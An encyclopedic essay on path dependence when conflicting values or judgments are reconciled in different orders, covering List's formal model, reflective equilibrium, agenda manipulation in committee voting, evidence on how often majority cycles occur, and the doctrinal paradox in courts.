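# Path dependence when conflicting values are reconciled in different orders

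## What does it mean for reconciled values to depend on order?

People, committees and whole societies hold conflicting values, and they usually deal with the conflicts one at a time. A parliament votes on amendments one after another, a court decides each case in light of earlier ones, and someone thinking about ethics works through one puzzle before taking up the next. The order often makes no difference, but sometimes it determines where they end up, even though nobody's starting values have changed and nobody has made a logical error. Economists, political scientists, logicians and moral philosophers have studied this, mostly under the name *path dependence*.

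### A suit and two children

Suppose a man finds each of these claims plausible when he thinks about it by itself:

- (a) It is wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit.
- (b) It is permissible to buy an expensive suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
- (c) The two cases do not differ morally.

The example is based on one by the philosopher Peter Singer, who used a drowning child to argue that people in rich countries owe the distant poor far more than they give. Any two of the claims can be true together, but not all three. If (c) means that either both acts are permissible or neither is, then (a) and (c) imply that buying the suit is wrong, (b) and (c) imply that letting the child drown is permissible, and (a) and (b) imply that the cases differ.

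Suppose the man now settles the claims one at a time and does not revise his earlier decisions. He accepts each claim unless it contradicts what he has already accepted, in which case he accepts its opposite. He always accepts the first two claims, because any two are consistent, and always rejects the last.

| Order | Claim he gives up | Where he ends |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c or b, a, c | (c) | He must save the drowning child, he may buy the suit, and the cases differ |
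| a, c, b or c, a, b | (b) | He must save the drowning child, and he may not buy the suit instead of donating |
| b, c, a or c, b, a | (a) | He may buy the suit, and he may let the child drown to save one |

The six orders lead to three results, two orders to each, and the results differ greatly. In one, the man sends abroad the money that he spends at the tailor's in another. In the third, he may walk past the pond. Most people who reached the result in the bottom row would go back and look for the step where they went wrong, but the man's rule gives him no way to do so.

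### Procedure, endpoint, path

A *reconciliation procedure* is any rule or process that takes conflicting values, preferences or judgments and returns a set that no longer conflicts. The man's rule is one, and a long argument with a friend can be another. The *endpoint* is the set of values at which the procedure stops. A procedure is *path-dependent*, or order-dependent, when handling the same inputs in a different order gives a different endpoint.

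List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, states this idea in formal logic. An agent (a person, or a group acting together) has an initial disposition on every claim, which is the verdict it would give if it considered that claim alone. The agent then considers the claims in some order. If the claims it has already accepted imply that the new one is true or false, it follows the implication, even against its disposition. Otherwise it follows its disposition. List calls this rule *priority to the past*, and it is the rule the man uses. The set of claims the agent has accepted by the end is M(δ, Ω), where δ is its dispositions and Ω is the order. The process is path-dependent if there are two orders, Ω₁ and Ω₂, that lead from the same dispositions to different sets, so that M(δ, Ω₁) ≠ M(δ, Ω₂).

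List distinguishes strong path dependence from weak. Path dependence is strong when one order leads the agent to accept a claim and another order leads it to accept that claim's negation. All three claims about the suit behave this way. The weak form requires only that different orders lead to different endpoints, which need not contradict each other. For example, a second man might accept (a) and (c) but have no inclination either way about (b). If he considers (a) and (c) first, he concludes that buying the suit is wrong, because they imply it. If he considers the suit first, he forms no view on it, then accepts (a) and (c), and ends with no recorded view about suits.

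List also mentions the opposite of priority to the past, priority to the present, under which the agent keeps its disposition on the new claim and revises older commitments to fit it. This rule does not settle which older commitment to give up, so it needs a supplement. Suppose the man always discards the oldest. With the order a, b, c, he now gives up (a), whereas under priority to the past he gave up (c). The result is still path dependent, since there are still three endpoints with two orders leading to each, but he now loses the claim he considered first.

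The man could avoid this dependence on order by comparing all three claims at once and giving up the one he is least sure of. If that is (c), he gives up (c) regardless of the order in which he met them. Conflicting values therefore produce path dependence only when the procedure for reconciling them is sensitive to order.

The term "path dependence" has an older use in voting theory, where it describes contests whose winner depends on the order in which a group compares the options two at a time. Gold and List (2004) point out in *Framing as Path Dependence* that this is a special case of the logical notion, because each comparison can be treated as a claim of the form "x is preferred to y", and a series of pairwise choices then becomes a series of claims to accept or reject.

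### What it is easily confused with

Social scientists have come to use the term "path dependence" much more loosely. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, complains that it has become a fashionable way of saying that history matters, and tries to restore some distinctions, several of which also apply to values.

Different starting values can lead to different endpoints even when order has no effect. A woman who never believed (b) has no conflict to resolve, so she arrives at (a) and (c) whatever the order. If she and the man disagree at the end, the most likely reason is that they disagreed at the start. Different experiences along the way can also lead to different endpoints, even if their order doesn't matter. Page coined the term "phat dependence" (an anagram of "path") for processes that depend on which events have occurred but not on their order. His example is a standard model in which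 someone draws a ball from an urn, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. The chance of drawing red next depends on how many reds have come up so far, regardless of their order. Similarly, a person who has heard a good argument may reach a different conclusion from someone who never heard it. Showing path dependence in the strict sense would require giving both people the same arguments and varying only the order.

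Order dependence also differs from chance. If the man tossed coins to decide which claim to drop, he could take the claims in the same order twice and end with different results. Under his actual rule, the order a, b, c always removes (c). A process can involve both. Page gives the example of common-law courts, where precedent lends weight to early decisions but judges can and do overturn them, so early decisions affect the probability of later outcomes without determining them. In such a process, order matters if changing it changes how likely each endpoint is. A single pair of runs with different results is weak evidence of this, because chance alone could explain the difference.

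A ranking of values by importance is perhaps the hardest thing to distinguish from order, because the arithmetic is the same. If the man thinks (a) weightier than (b) and (b) weightier than (c), and works down from the top, he loses (c), while someone with the reverse ranking loses (a). But a ranking is itself one of the values that go into the procedure, and it gives the man a reason for what he gives up, whereas having read about the drowning child on Monday and the distant one on Tuesday does not. In List's model, Ω can stand for either order in time or order of logical priority. He finds giving priority to the past most plausible when earlier claims are weightier, or when an outside demand, such as legal precedent, requires earlier decisions to stand.

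Page also notes that a process may depend on its history at each step and still arrive at the same place in the long run. His example is elections in early Stuart England, where eligible men took turns in office. Who held a seat at a given time depended on who had held it before, but over the long run each man held it about equally often. Similarly, a person's opinions halfway through a period of reflection might depend heavily on what she read first, while her final opinions did not. If people in an experiment give different answers after different sequences, the experiment shows an *order effect*, a measured change in answers caused by sequence. Showing that the difference would last to the endpoint takes further evidence.

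### Where the dependence comes from

Path dependence gets into a procedure by at least three routes, and one procedure may contain all of them.

The rule for reconciling values may be sequential, with each step using only some of them. The textbook case is a committee that compares options two at a time and eliminates the loser. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the option introduced last will win.

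Early decisions may limit later ones. A government that has promised to keep taxes low must refuse some spending, though List observes that it would have approved that spending had it come up first. Breaking the promise might cost the government money or damage its credibility.

Order may also matter because the steps change the person doing the judging. A novel, an argument or a year abroad can alter how someone weighs whatever comes next, so the dispositions that List's model holds fixed also change. Even if the man with the suit were free to reopen every earlier decision, he could still end up in different places if thinking about the pond first left him warmer towards strangers than thinking about his wardrobe first would have done. This is a reason to distinguish the two sources of path dependence, since permission to reconsider weakens the influence of early decisions but does not restore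 his original outlook.

### Idealized values

*Value idealization* means working out what someone would value with more information, better reasoning and more reflection. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with a simple case. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In an obvious sense, Fred wants box B, since he would ask for it if he knew the facts. Order doesn't matter in this correction, because Fred's goal stays the same and only his belief about how to reach it changes.

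But people usually appeal to idealization to settle harder cases, like the conflict over the suit, in which the man may have all the facts and still have to give something up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes gaps in someone's preferences that can be filled in exactly one way, typically because the person lacks knowledge or hasn't thought enough, from gaps that can be filled in several ways. Fred's case resembles the first kind. If the man's case resembles the second, more thinking will produce an answer, but thinking in a different order might have produced a different one. Some philosophers hold that what is valuable for a person is simply what her idealized self would value. On their view, the endpoint of idealization is the standard by which her present values can be mistaken, so if two equally good routes lead to different endpoints, she has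 two standards and no third one for choosing between them. Philosophers disagree about whether a fully informed person's values really would vary with the route.

Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), applies idealization to everyone at once. An artificial intelligence would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. He calls contradictions between wishes "muddle" and unpredictability or randomness in an idealized wish "spread". Path dependence can turn muddle into spread, because when the result depends on the order in which contradictory wishes are resolved, an unpredictable order makes the result unpredictable. Yudkowsky also thought that different reasonable definitions of the starting process might settle into different stable end states, or might all converge. He would accept either "as long as we end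 up in a Nice Place to Live". That remark concerns different starting points rather than different orders, but both raise the worry that there could be several stable endpoints.

### Reflective equilibrium

*Reflective equilibrium* is the state a person reaches by adjusting her judgments about cases and her general principles until they fit each other. The American philosopher John Rawls proposed it as a method for ethics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. The thinker begins with considered judgments, roughly those she makes when she is well informed, calm and has nothing to gain. She then looks for principles that would account for them, and when a principle conflicts with a judgment, she may revise either. In the narrow version, she does little more than make her initial judgments consistent.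 In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, she also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and other relevant theories.

A philosopher working on the suit this way might give up (b) because it conflicts with (c), or decide that distance matters and give up (c). She can revise any early decision, since Rawls treats even firm convictions as only "provisional fixed points". This removes one source of path dependence but does not guarantee a single answer, because all three endpoints in the table are consistent. A person who has reached any of them finds no further conflict among the three claims that would lead her to revise it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls granted that one person might have no unique equilibrium and that the "course of reflection itself" might affect the principles she settles on, but he set the question aside.

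Critics argue that a method with several possible results gives either no guidance about what to believe or arbitrary guidance. Defenders reply that the method is only meant to make beliefs better justified, and that two conflicting views might both be well justified. How damaging a second equilibrium would be seems to depend on how a person interpreted the first. If she took it as evidence about an independent moral truth, she now has conflicting evidence and a reason to keep investigating. If, like Rawls, she took it as a description of her own sense of justice, she has learned that her sense of justice has no single form.

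## How can the order of votes decide the winner?

Path dependence is easiest to study in voting, because researchers can write down the voters' preferences, hold them fixed and change only the order. Barberà and Gerber (2017) note in *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* that people have known since ancient times that order can matter, and cite a letter by the Roman senator Pliny the Younger from AD 105. The *agenda* is the order in which options come up for a vote, and whoever chooses it is the *agenda setter*.

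### Three voters, three agendas

Suppose the three members of a committee rank three options as follows:

- Voter 1: A, then B, then C
- Voter 2: B, then C, then A
- Voter 3: C, then A, then B

Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. This is a *majority cycle*, in which majority preferences go in a circle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem in 1785. The committee has no *Condorcet winner*, the modern term for an option that beats every other option in a two-way majority vote.

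Under the *amendment procedure*, which many legislatures use, voters choose between two options, then between the winner and the next option. With three options, there are three possible agendas.

| First vote | Second vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B (voters 1 and 3) | C beats A (voters 2 and 3) | C |
| B beats C (voters 1 and 2) | A beats B (voters 1 and 3) | A |
| C beats A (voters 2 and 3) | B beats C (voters 1 and 2) | B |

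The option that enters last always wins. Each option loses to exactly one other, so a setter who favours C only needs to eliminate B, which she can do by putting it against A in the first vote. A third vote, between the winner and the option eliminated first, would overturn any of these results. If C has just won, for example, voters 1 and 2 would replace it with B, but the rules have already eliminated B.

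### Policies with more than one dimension

A setter with three options has at most three results to choose from, but if policies can vary continuously along two or more dimensions, she can get almost anything. McKelvey (1976) proved this in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*. He treated each policy as a point in space and assumed that every voter has an ideal point, prefers whichever policy is closer to it, and votes honestly between the current policy and one proposal at a time. Under these assumptions, either some policy can withstand every challenge, or majority votes can lead from any policy *x* to any other policy *y* through a finite chain *x* = *p*₀, *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ = *y* in which a majority prefers each policy to the one before it.

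For example, Ann, Ben and Cara set a town's budget. Each proposal is a pair of numbers giving the change in spending on roads and on schools, in millions. Ann wants no change, (0, 0). Ben wants ten million more for roads, (10, 0), and Cara wants ten million more for schools, (0, 10). The current plan, (3, 3), is a fair compromise.

The setter draws a line through two voters' ideal points and reflects the current plan across it. The reflection is as far from each of those ideal points as the current plan is, so both voters are indifferent between the two. If she then moves the reflection slightly closer to the line, both prefer it to the current plan, and it passes however the third voter votes. She can do this with each pair of voters in turn.

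| Vote | Proposal (roads, schools) | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−2.9, 3) | Ann, Cara |
| 2 | (−2.9, −2.9) | Ann, Ben |
| 3 | (12.8, 12.8) | Ben, Cara |
| 4 | (−12.7, 12.8) | Ann, Cara |
| 5 | (−12.7, −12.7) | Ann, Ben |
| 6 | (22.6, 22.6) | Ben, Cara |
| 7 | (20, 10) | Ann, Ben, Cara |

Six votes move the plan almost 20 million outwards on both budgets, and another six would move it about as far again. Eventually the plan is farther from all three voters than the one the setter wants. She then proposes the plan she wants, and it passes unanimously. Here she wanted (20, 10), but she could have chosen any other point. Every proposal won a majority, even though Ann, Ben and Cara would each rather have kept (3, 3) than end up with the final plan.

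With any odd number of voters, the setter can use *median lines*, which have at least half of the ideal points on or to each side of them. The trick fails if all the median lines cross at one point, because reflecting a policy across a line through that point never takes it farther from the point. That point then beats every other policy. For three voters, the median lines all cross at one point only when the ideal points lie on a straight line. In large elections, this requires a symmetry among voters that *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) calls highly unlikely.

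The result doesn't depend much on measuring preferences by distance. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) assumes only that each voter's preferences are continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Agendas can still reach almost any point, including points that every voter likes less than some alternative.

McKelvey proved that such an agenda exists, but not that a real committee would follow it. The setter needs to know everyone's ideal point, and nobody can be allowed to stop the process after the third vote, when the town is about to spend an extra 25.6 million. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller study this difficulty using the *yolk*, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. A proposal can defeat the current policy only if it is at most two yolk radii farther from the yolk's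 centre than the current policy is. In the budget example the radius is about 2.9 million, so a single vote can move the plan at most about 5.9 million farther out. If the voters were arranged more symmetrically, the yolk would be smaller and the setter would need more rounds of voting. Moving policy towards the centre is much easier than moving it away, and Feld and colleagues expect plausible agendas to end near the middle.

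### The flying club

The best-known attempt to use an agenda this way took place in a large flying club that was about to decide on the size and composition of its fleet. Its members included Charles Plott, an economist who also gave path independence its standard formal statement, and his colleague Michael Levine. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) reports that preliminary meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, about which members still disagreed strongly. The club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and an opportunity to shape the agenda.

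A meeting can't vote on a few hundred fleets two at a time in one evening, so it has to vote between sets of options, for instance by first deciding whether to have any large aircraft. This gives the setter another source of power, because she chooses how to group the options as well as when they come up. Suppose five pilots are choosing among three fleets. Two rank them A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. There is no cycle, since B beats both A and C by three votes to two.

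If the chair first asks whether to buy B or one of the others, and each pilot supports the set containing his favourite, B loses by four votes to one. A then beats C. If the chair first asks whether to buy C or one of the others, C loses and B then beats A. So grouping the options can defeat a Condorcet winner. But the result also depends on how pilots judge a set. If they all voted to avoid their least favourite fleet, B would win unanimously against the set of A and C.

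Plott and Levine dealt with this uncertainty by assuming that each voter applies one of several decision rules, each with some probability. They then tested the theory on groups in the laboratory. Levine and Plott (1975) had already reported applying the theory to a real decision and running several series of experiments. According to Plott and Levine, the experimental results indicate that the club's decision was not an accident.

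One meeting is weak evidence that the agenda decided the outcome, because the members might have chosen the same fleet under any agenda and no one can rerun the meeting to check. Experimenters can test the effect by giving people known preferences and comparing their decisions under different agendas. Even so, Plott and Levine claimed only that an agenda can control a group's decision "within a range of circumstances", and said that nobody yet knew the boundaries of that range.

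### When voters look ahead

So far the voters have been naive, supporting whichever option they prefer in the current vote and ignoring later votes. More sophisticated voters would reason backwards from the last vote, which game theorists call *backward induction*.

In the same three-voter committee, A faces B first and the winner faces C. Voter 1 likes A best, but she can see that C, her least favourite, would beat A in the second vote, while B would beat C. The first vote is therefore effectively a choice between C and B, so she votes for B. Voter 2 does too, and B wins.

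| Order | Winner if voters are naive | Winner if voters look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A against B, then C | C | B |
| B against C, then A | A | C |
| C against A, then B | B | A |

When voters look ahead, the winner changes under every agenda, but the agenda still matters. The winner is now the option that beats the last entrant, so a setter who wants C brings in A last instead of C. She has to know whether the voters are naive or sophisticated, though, because an agenda that elects her favourite with naive voters elects something else with sophisticated ones.

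Barberà and Gerber compare the agenda setter's power under the amendment procedure and the *successive procedure*, in which options come up for approval one at a time and the first to gain approval wins. If voters look ahead, the order of votes cannot change the result under either procedure if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. (For majorities other than a simple one, they define a winner as an option that gets the required number of votes against every other option, while no other option gets that number against it.) When there is no such winner, the setter can reach at least as many results under the successive procedure as under the amendment procedure, and sometimes more.

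One of their examples has four options and three voters:

- Voter 1: Y, X, W, Z
- Voter 2: W, Z, Y, X
- Voter 3: Z, Y, X, W

All three voters prefer Y to X, but if the options come up for approval in the order X, W, Z, Y, the committee will approve X immediately because its members think ahead. If X and W were rejected, voters 2 and 3 would approve Z because they prefer it to Y. Rejecting W would therefore lead to Z, so voters 1 and 2, who prefer W to Z, would approve W. Rejecting X would therefore lead to W, so voters 1 and 3, who prefer X to W, approve X. Under the amendment procedure, no order produces X if voters look ahead.

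Barberà and Gerber find that simple majority leaves the setter powerless for the widest range of preferences, so requiring a larger majority is not a dependable defence against manipulation. A low threshold makes it easier for an option to get the required votes against every other option, but also easier for the others to get them against it. A high threshold makes both harder, and simple majority balances the two effects. When voters' preferences do allow manipulation, no single threshold always minimizes it.

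### When preferences lie on a line

The Scottish economist Duncan Black found a condition that rules out cycles. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options can be arranged in a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes options less the farther they lie from it on either side. If the options are a low, a moderate and a high tax, for example, a voter whose favourite is the moderate tax may rank either of the others second, but no voter ranks the moderate tax last.

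If an odd number of voters are ordered from left to right by their favourite options, the median voter's favourite beats any option further right, because she and everyone to her left prefer it, and together they are a majority. It beats any option further left for the same reason. Her favourite is therefore a Condorcet winner, and under the amendment procedure it wins no matter when it enters, as long as voters are honest. The three-voter committee violates the condition however its options are lined up, because whichever option goes in the middle is some voter's last choice.

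Single-peaked preferences give much weaker protection when there are two issues. The setter could lead Ann, Ben and Cara to any budget, even though each has a single ideal budget and dislikes moving away from it in any direction, which is the natural two-dimensional version of a single peak.

### When the committee ranks everything

Committees often need a full ranking, such as when a hiring committee decides whom to approach if its first choice declines, or a political party ranks its candidates for an election. In *Agenda-manipulation in ranking*, Curello and Sinander (2020) study a chair who builds such a ranking from majority votes on pairs. The winner of each vote ranks above the loser. If x already ranks above y and y above z, x ranks above z without a vote. This is List's priority to the past, applied to rankings instead of logically linked propositions.

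Suppose the chair wants the ranking A, B, C. She doesn't know how anyone will vote, and she first puts B against C. The table shows what happens next if the majority preferences form a cycle, for each direction the cycle can run.

| Majorities prefer | First vote | Chair then offers | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B, B to C, C to A | B beats C | A against B | A, B, C |
| A to B, B to C, C to A | B beats C | A against C | B, C, A |
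| A to C, C to B, B to A | C beats B | A against C | A, C, B |
| A to C, C to B, B to A | C beats B | A against B | C, B, A |

In each cycle, her choice of one question decides whether her favourite finishes at the top or the bottom. She always does best by offering A against the winner of the first vote. In the second row she makes what Curello and Sinander call missing an opportunity. B already ranked above C, so a win for A over B would have placed A above C without a separate vote. In the last row she takes a risk. C already ranked above B, so when A lost to B it also fell below C, although a majority prefers A to C.

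The general method is a sorting algorithm called *insertion sort*. The chair starts with her two least favourite options. She then takes her next least favourite and puts it to a vote against the top option in the existing ranking. If it loses, she puts it against the second option, and so on down until it wins a vote or reaches the bottom. She repeats this for each remaining option, bringing in her favourite last.

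Curello and Sinander prove that this strategy is *regret-free*. Whatever the majorities turn out to be, no other sequence of votes could have produced a ranking that agrees with the chair's on all the same pairs and on at least one more. She therefore does as well, in this sense, as a chair who knew every vote in advance. They also prove that the regret-free strategies are exactly those that never miss an opportunity or take a risk, so a chair can follow one by checking one question at a time.

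This result is more worrying than McKelvey's in one respect, because the chair needs only her own preferences and a simple rule, while McKelvey's agenda setter needs detailed knowledge of the voters. But she too can influence the outcome only when majority preferences are cyclical. If they already form a consistent ranking, every sequence of votes produces that ranking. The model also assumes that the vote on a pair doesn't depend on earlier votes. This assumption would fail if people voted strategically, although Curello and Sinander cite evidence that honest voting is the norm in many important institutions, including the US Congress.

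### How common are majority cycles?

If agendas get most of their power from cycles, they have less power when cycles are rare. The best recent evidence indicates that cycles almost never occur in national elections. Barbaro and Kurella used post-election surveys from 59 countries, covering 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections from 1996 to 2021. About 424,000 respondents had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. The researchers turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair of options in each election.

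None of the parliamentary elections had a cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner. One presidential election did, in Peru in 2011, but the cycle disappeared when the sample was weighted to correct for groups of voters it might under-represent. To check that sampling error was not hiding cycles, each sample was redrawn 10,000 times. In 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones, no redrawn sample contained such a cycle. Cycles lower down, among parties that had all lost to the winner, were also rare. Of 8,099 possible sets of three options, five (0.06%) were cyclic. Those lower cycles cannot affect who comes first in a series of pairwise votes, but they would matter to a chair assembling a full ranking.

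Their explanation is that voters' preferences are roughly single-peaked, even though very few electorates meet Black's condition exactly. In the Dutch election of 2017, for instance, the centre-left party D66 beat the conservative VVD by only 342 respondents to 327, and the VVD beat the Green Left by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would have created a cycle. But only 50 of the 938 respondents held the ranking that would help reverse both, with the Green Left first, the VVD second and D66 last. Fewer than a fifth ranked D66 last of the three. Adding more voters like the existing ones is therefore very unlikely to produce a cycle, despite the narrow margins.

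*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) reports a Condorcet winner in most elections for which it has ranked ballots: 536 of 538 American elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections. Some of the exceptions were cycles. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson won under the city's rules, which eliminated Manigo first because she had the fewest first preferences. If the same voters had instead voted honestly on one pair at a time, with Manigo entering last, she would have won. *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2001) reports an earlier cycle in a Danish poll about voters' preferred prime minister.

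Condorcet winners seem less common in small groups than in national elections. Todd and Volić examined 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, and only 73.62% had a Condorcet winner. The polls with a winner had an average of nine options and 33 ballots. Andrew Myers, who runs the service, found a Condorcet winner in 83% of non-political polls with at least ten votes and 98.8% of those with at least 300, according to Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion*. Some of the polls without a winner probably had ties rather than cycles, since ties are common when few people vote. Still, results from national elections are weak evidence that a committee of five or ten people with a long list of options will have a Condorcet winner.

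This evidence also covers a narrower case than McKelvey's theorem. The surveys asked about at most nine existing parties, whereas McKelvey's setter can invent proposals, as she does in the budget example to win over a particular pair of voters each time. Barbaro and Kurella found that describing voters' ratings took two or three underlying dimensions in most elections, so the conditions for McKelvey's theorem may well hold even where the parties on the ballot form no cycle. The order of votes is more likely to decide the result in a legislature that can keep amending a bill than in an electorate choosing among existing parties.

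### One person with several criteria

The three voters could also be three criteria in one person's head. Suppose a woman is comparing three jobs. She ranks them A, B, C on pay; B, C, A on interest; and C, A, B on location. If she prefers whichever job is better on most criteria, her preferences form the same cycle as the committee's. If the offers arrive one at a time and she turns down the loser of each comparison, she will accept the last one to arrive.

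Curello and Sinander suggest a similar reading of their model, in which the committee is a leader with inconsistent judgments and the chair is a crafty advisor who chooses the order in which the leader compares pairs of options. Their examples are Henry VIII with Cardinal Wolsey and Louis XIII with Cardinal Richelieu. Even without an advisor, the order in which job offers happen to arrive can affect which one a person takes.

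Cycles are rare in elections because voters' preferences share a left-right dimension, but there is no obvious reason why rankings by pay, interest and location would have a common structure. This makes the election evidence hard to apply to one person's criteria. A person also has only a few criteria, so the small online polls may be a closer comparison than national electorates. Still, criteria are not people, and those polls can't be used to estimate how often one person's criteria produce a cycle.

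A person choosing between jobs, however, can avoid cycles more easily than a committee can. Instead of counting the criteria on which one job beats another, she can score how good each job is on each criterion, then add up the weighted scores. The totals cannot form a cycle, whatever order she considers the jobs in. A committee could try the same with its members' preferences, but it would have to compare how strongly different members feel, and members would have an incentive to exaggerate. A person may also find it hard to weigh her own criteria, but she doesn't have to deal with that incentive.

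If she does count criteria, she faces McKelvey's problem as well as the simple cycle. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara stand for three of her values, each with a different ideal division of her time between work and family. She could revise her plans repeatedly, making each change an improvement on two of the three values, and still end up with a life that is worse on all three than the one she started with. She would miss this if she compared each plan only with the previous one and never compared the final plan with the first.

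## When do linked judgments change with the order in which they are settled?

Votes on pairs of options are one kind of linked judgment, because anyone who ranks A above B and B above C is committed to ranking A above C. Courts, governments and individuals also face questions whose links are less regular, and the order in which they settle those questions can determine the answers too.

### Three judges and a contract

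A court of three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law she is liable if and only if the contract was valid (p) and she broke it (q).

| | Valid (p) | Broken (q) | Liable (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict each other. Legal scholars call this the *doctrinal paradox*.

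Suppose the court decides one question at a time by majority and lets earlier decisions stand. If it starts with validity and breach, it finds that the contract was valid and that the defendant broke it, both by two votes to one. It must then hold her liable, although two of the three judges think she isn't. If the court starts with liability instead, it finds her not liable, and then finds the contract valid. Because breaking a valid contract would have made her liable, the court must conclude that she didn't break it, although two of the judges think she did.

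Peleg and Zamir (2018), in *Judgments aggregation by a sequential majority procedure*, work through all six orders.

| Order | Court's findings | Majority it overrules |
|---|---|---|
| p, q, liability or q, p, liability | Valid, broken, liable | On liability |
| p, liability, q or liability, p, q | Valid, not broken, not liable | On breach |
| q, liability, p or liability, q, p | Not valid, broken, not liable | On validity |

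The pattern is the same as with the suit and the drowning child, except that there the man's own inclinations conflicted, while here the conflict appears only when the judges' views are combined.

### List's model in more detail

List's model covers both individuals and groups, because a group's disposition on a claim can be its majority verdict. The agent considers a finite list of propositions, which includes the negation of each one and excludes any that are true or false by logic alone. If the agent is disposed to accept a proposition φ, then δ(φ) = 1, and otherwise δ(φ) = 0. A zero does not amount to rejection, because an agent with no view about φ has a zero for both φ and its negation, ¬φ.

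Under priority to the past, the agent's disposition on φ counts only if its earlier decisions imply neither φ nor ¬φ. It then accepts φ when δ(φ) = 1 and accepts nothing when δ(φ) = 0. The endpoint is always consistent, because the agent never accepts anything that contradicts what it has already accepted. A consistent endpoint therefore doesn't show that the agent started from consistent views, or that it chose well between conflicting ones.

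### Which dispositions make order matter

List distinguishes several ways of being rational. An agent is *weakly consistent* if it never accepts both a proposition and its negation. It is *strongly consistent* if everything it accepts could be true together. It is *deductively closed* if it accepts every proposition under consideration that follows from others it accepts. The court is weakly consistent, since no majority backs both a proposition and its negation. But it isn't strongly consistent, because it accepts p, q and "not both p and q". It also isn't deductively closed, because it accepts p and accepts q but doesn't accept "both p and q".

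| Agent's dispositions | Effect of order |
|---|---|
| Strongly consistent and deductively closed | None |
| Strongly consistent but not deductively closed | Weak only: the agent accepts some claim in one order and leaves it open in another |
| Not strongly consistent | Strong: the agent accepts some claim in one order and its negation in another |

Strong path dependence occurs if and only if strong consistency fails. Among strongly consistent agents, weak path dependence occurs if and only if deductive closure fails. If the agent is weakly consistent and has a view on every question, as the court does, the middle row cannot apply, because strong consistency then fails whenever closure does.

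The proof for the bottom row has two parts. In the first, List shows that some order leads an agent to accept φ exactly when the agent is disposed to accept a consistent set of propositions that implies φ. If such a set exists, an order that begins with it leads the agent to accept every member, since none conflicts with the others, and if φ comes next the agent has to accept φ too. Conversely, if some order leads the agent to φ, then either the agent was already disposed to accept φ or its earlier commitments implied φ, and those commitments all trace back to propositions it was disposed to accept.

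Now suppose the agent's dispositions are not strongly consistent. Let Ψ contain as many of the propositions it is disposed to accept as fit together without contradiction. At least one such proposition, ψ, is left out. Adding ψ to Ψ would create a contradiction, so Ψ implies ¬ψ. The agent therefore accepts ψ if it starts with ψ, and ¬ψ if it starts with Ψ. For the court, Ψ could contain p and q, and ψ would be "not both p and q". Conversely, if one order leads to φ and another to ¬φ, the agent must have been disposed to accept one set of propositions that implies φ and another that implies ¬φ. The propositions in these two sets can't all be true, so strong consistency fails.

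One of List's lemmas implies that if order makes no difference under priority to the past, the agent's final judgments exactly match its initial dispositions. This is because any proposition could have come first, and the agent would then have followed its disposition on it. So if reconciling values this way requires the agent to override any of its initial dispositions, the result depends on the order.

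### One person's values

The theorem applies to individuals as well as groups. List imagines a man who finds each of these claims plausible:

- Young people should be free to decide their own life plans after school.
- If they should be free to do so, compulsory national service is not justifiable.
- Compulsory national service reduces crime by young people.
- If it reduces crime by young people, it is justifiable.
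- Compulsory national service is justifiable.

No two of these claims contradict each other, so he might not notice the conflict. If he starts with the two claims about freedom, he concludes that national service is unjustifiable. He then accepts that it reduces crime, and so has to deny that reducing crime would justify it. If he starts with the two claims about crime, he concludes that service is justifiable. He then accepts that young people's freedom would rule it out, and so has to deny that they should be free to plan their own lives. He reasons validly at every step of both arguments.

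How many endpoints can he reach? Nehring, Pivato and Puppe (2014), in *The Condorcet set*, answer this for groups. A consistent set of judgments is the endpoint of some order exactly when no other consistent set agrees with the majority on all the same questions and at least one more. The argument works equally well for one person's dispositions, provided he has a view on every question, and it gives the man four endpoints:

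| Where he ends on national service | Other claim he gives up |
|---|---|
| Justifiable | Young people should be free to plan their lives |
| Justifiable | Their freedom would rule out national service |
| Not justifiable | National service reduces crime |
| Not justifiable | Reducing crime would justify it |

He gives up only one of his five original claims in the top two rows, but two in the bottom two, where he also gives up his belief that service was justifiable. Nothing in the procedure favours the orders in which he gives up fewer claims. In the third row, he drops a belief about the causes of crime because it clashed with his values, without looking at any evidence about crime.

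List observes that an individual can avoid path dependence by being rational enough, meaning that their dispositions are strongly consistent and deductively closed. This is not much help to someone whose values conflict, because they would need to resolve the conflict before starting the procedure meant to resolve it. Closure is also demanding, since hardly anyone has worked out everything that follows from their beliefs. List leaves open the empirical question of how often people fail to meet these conditions.

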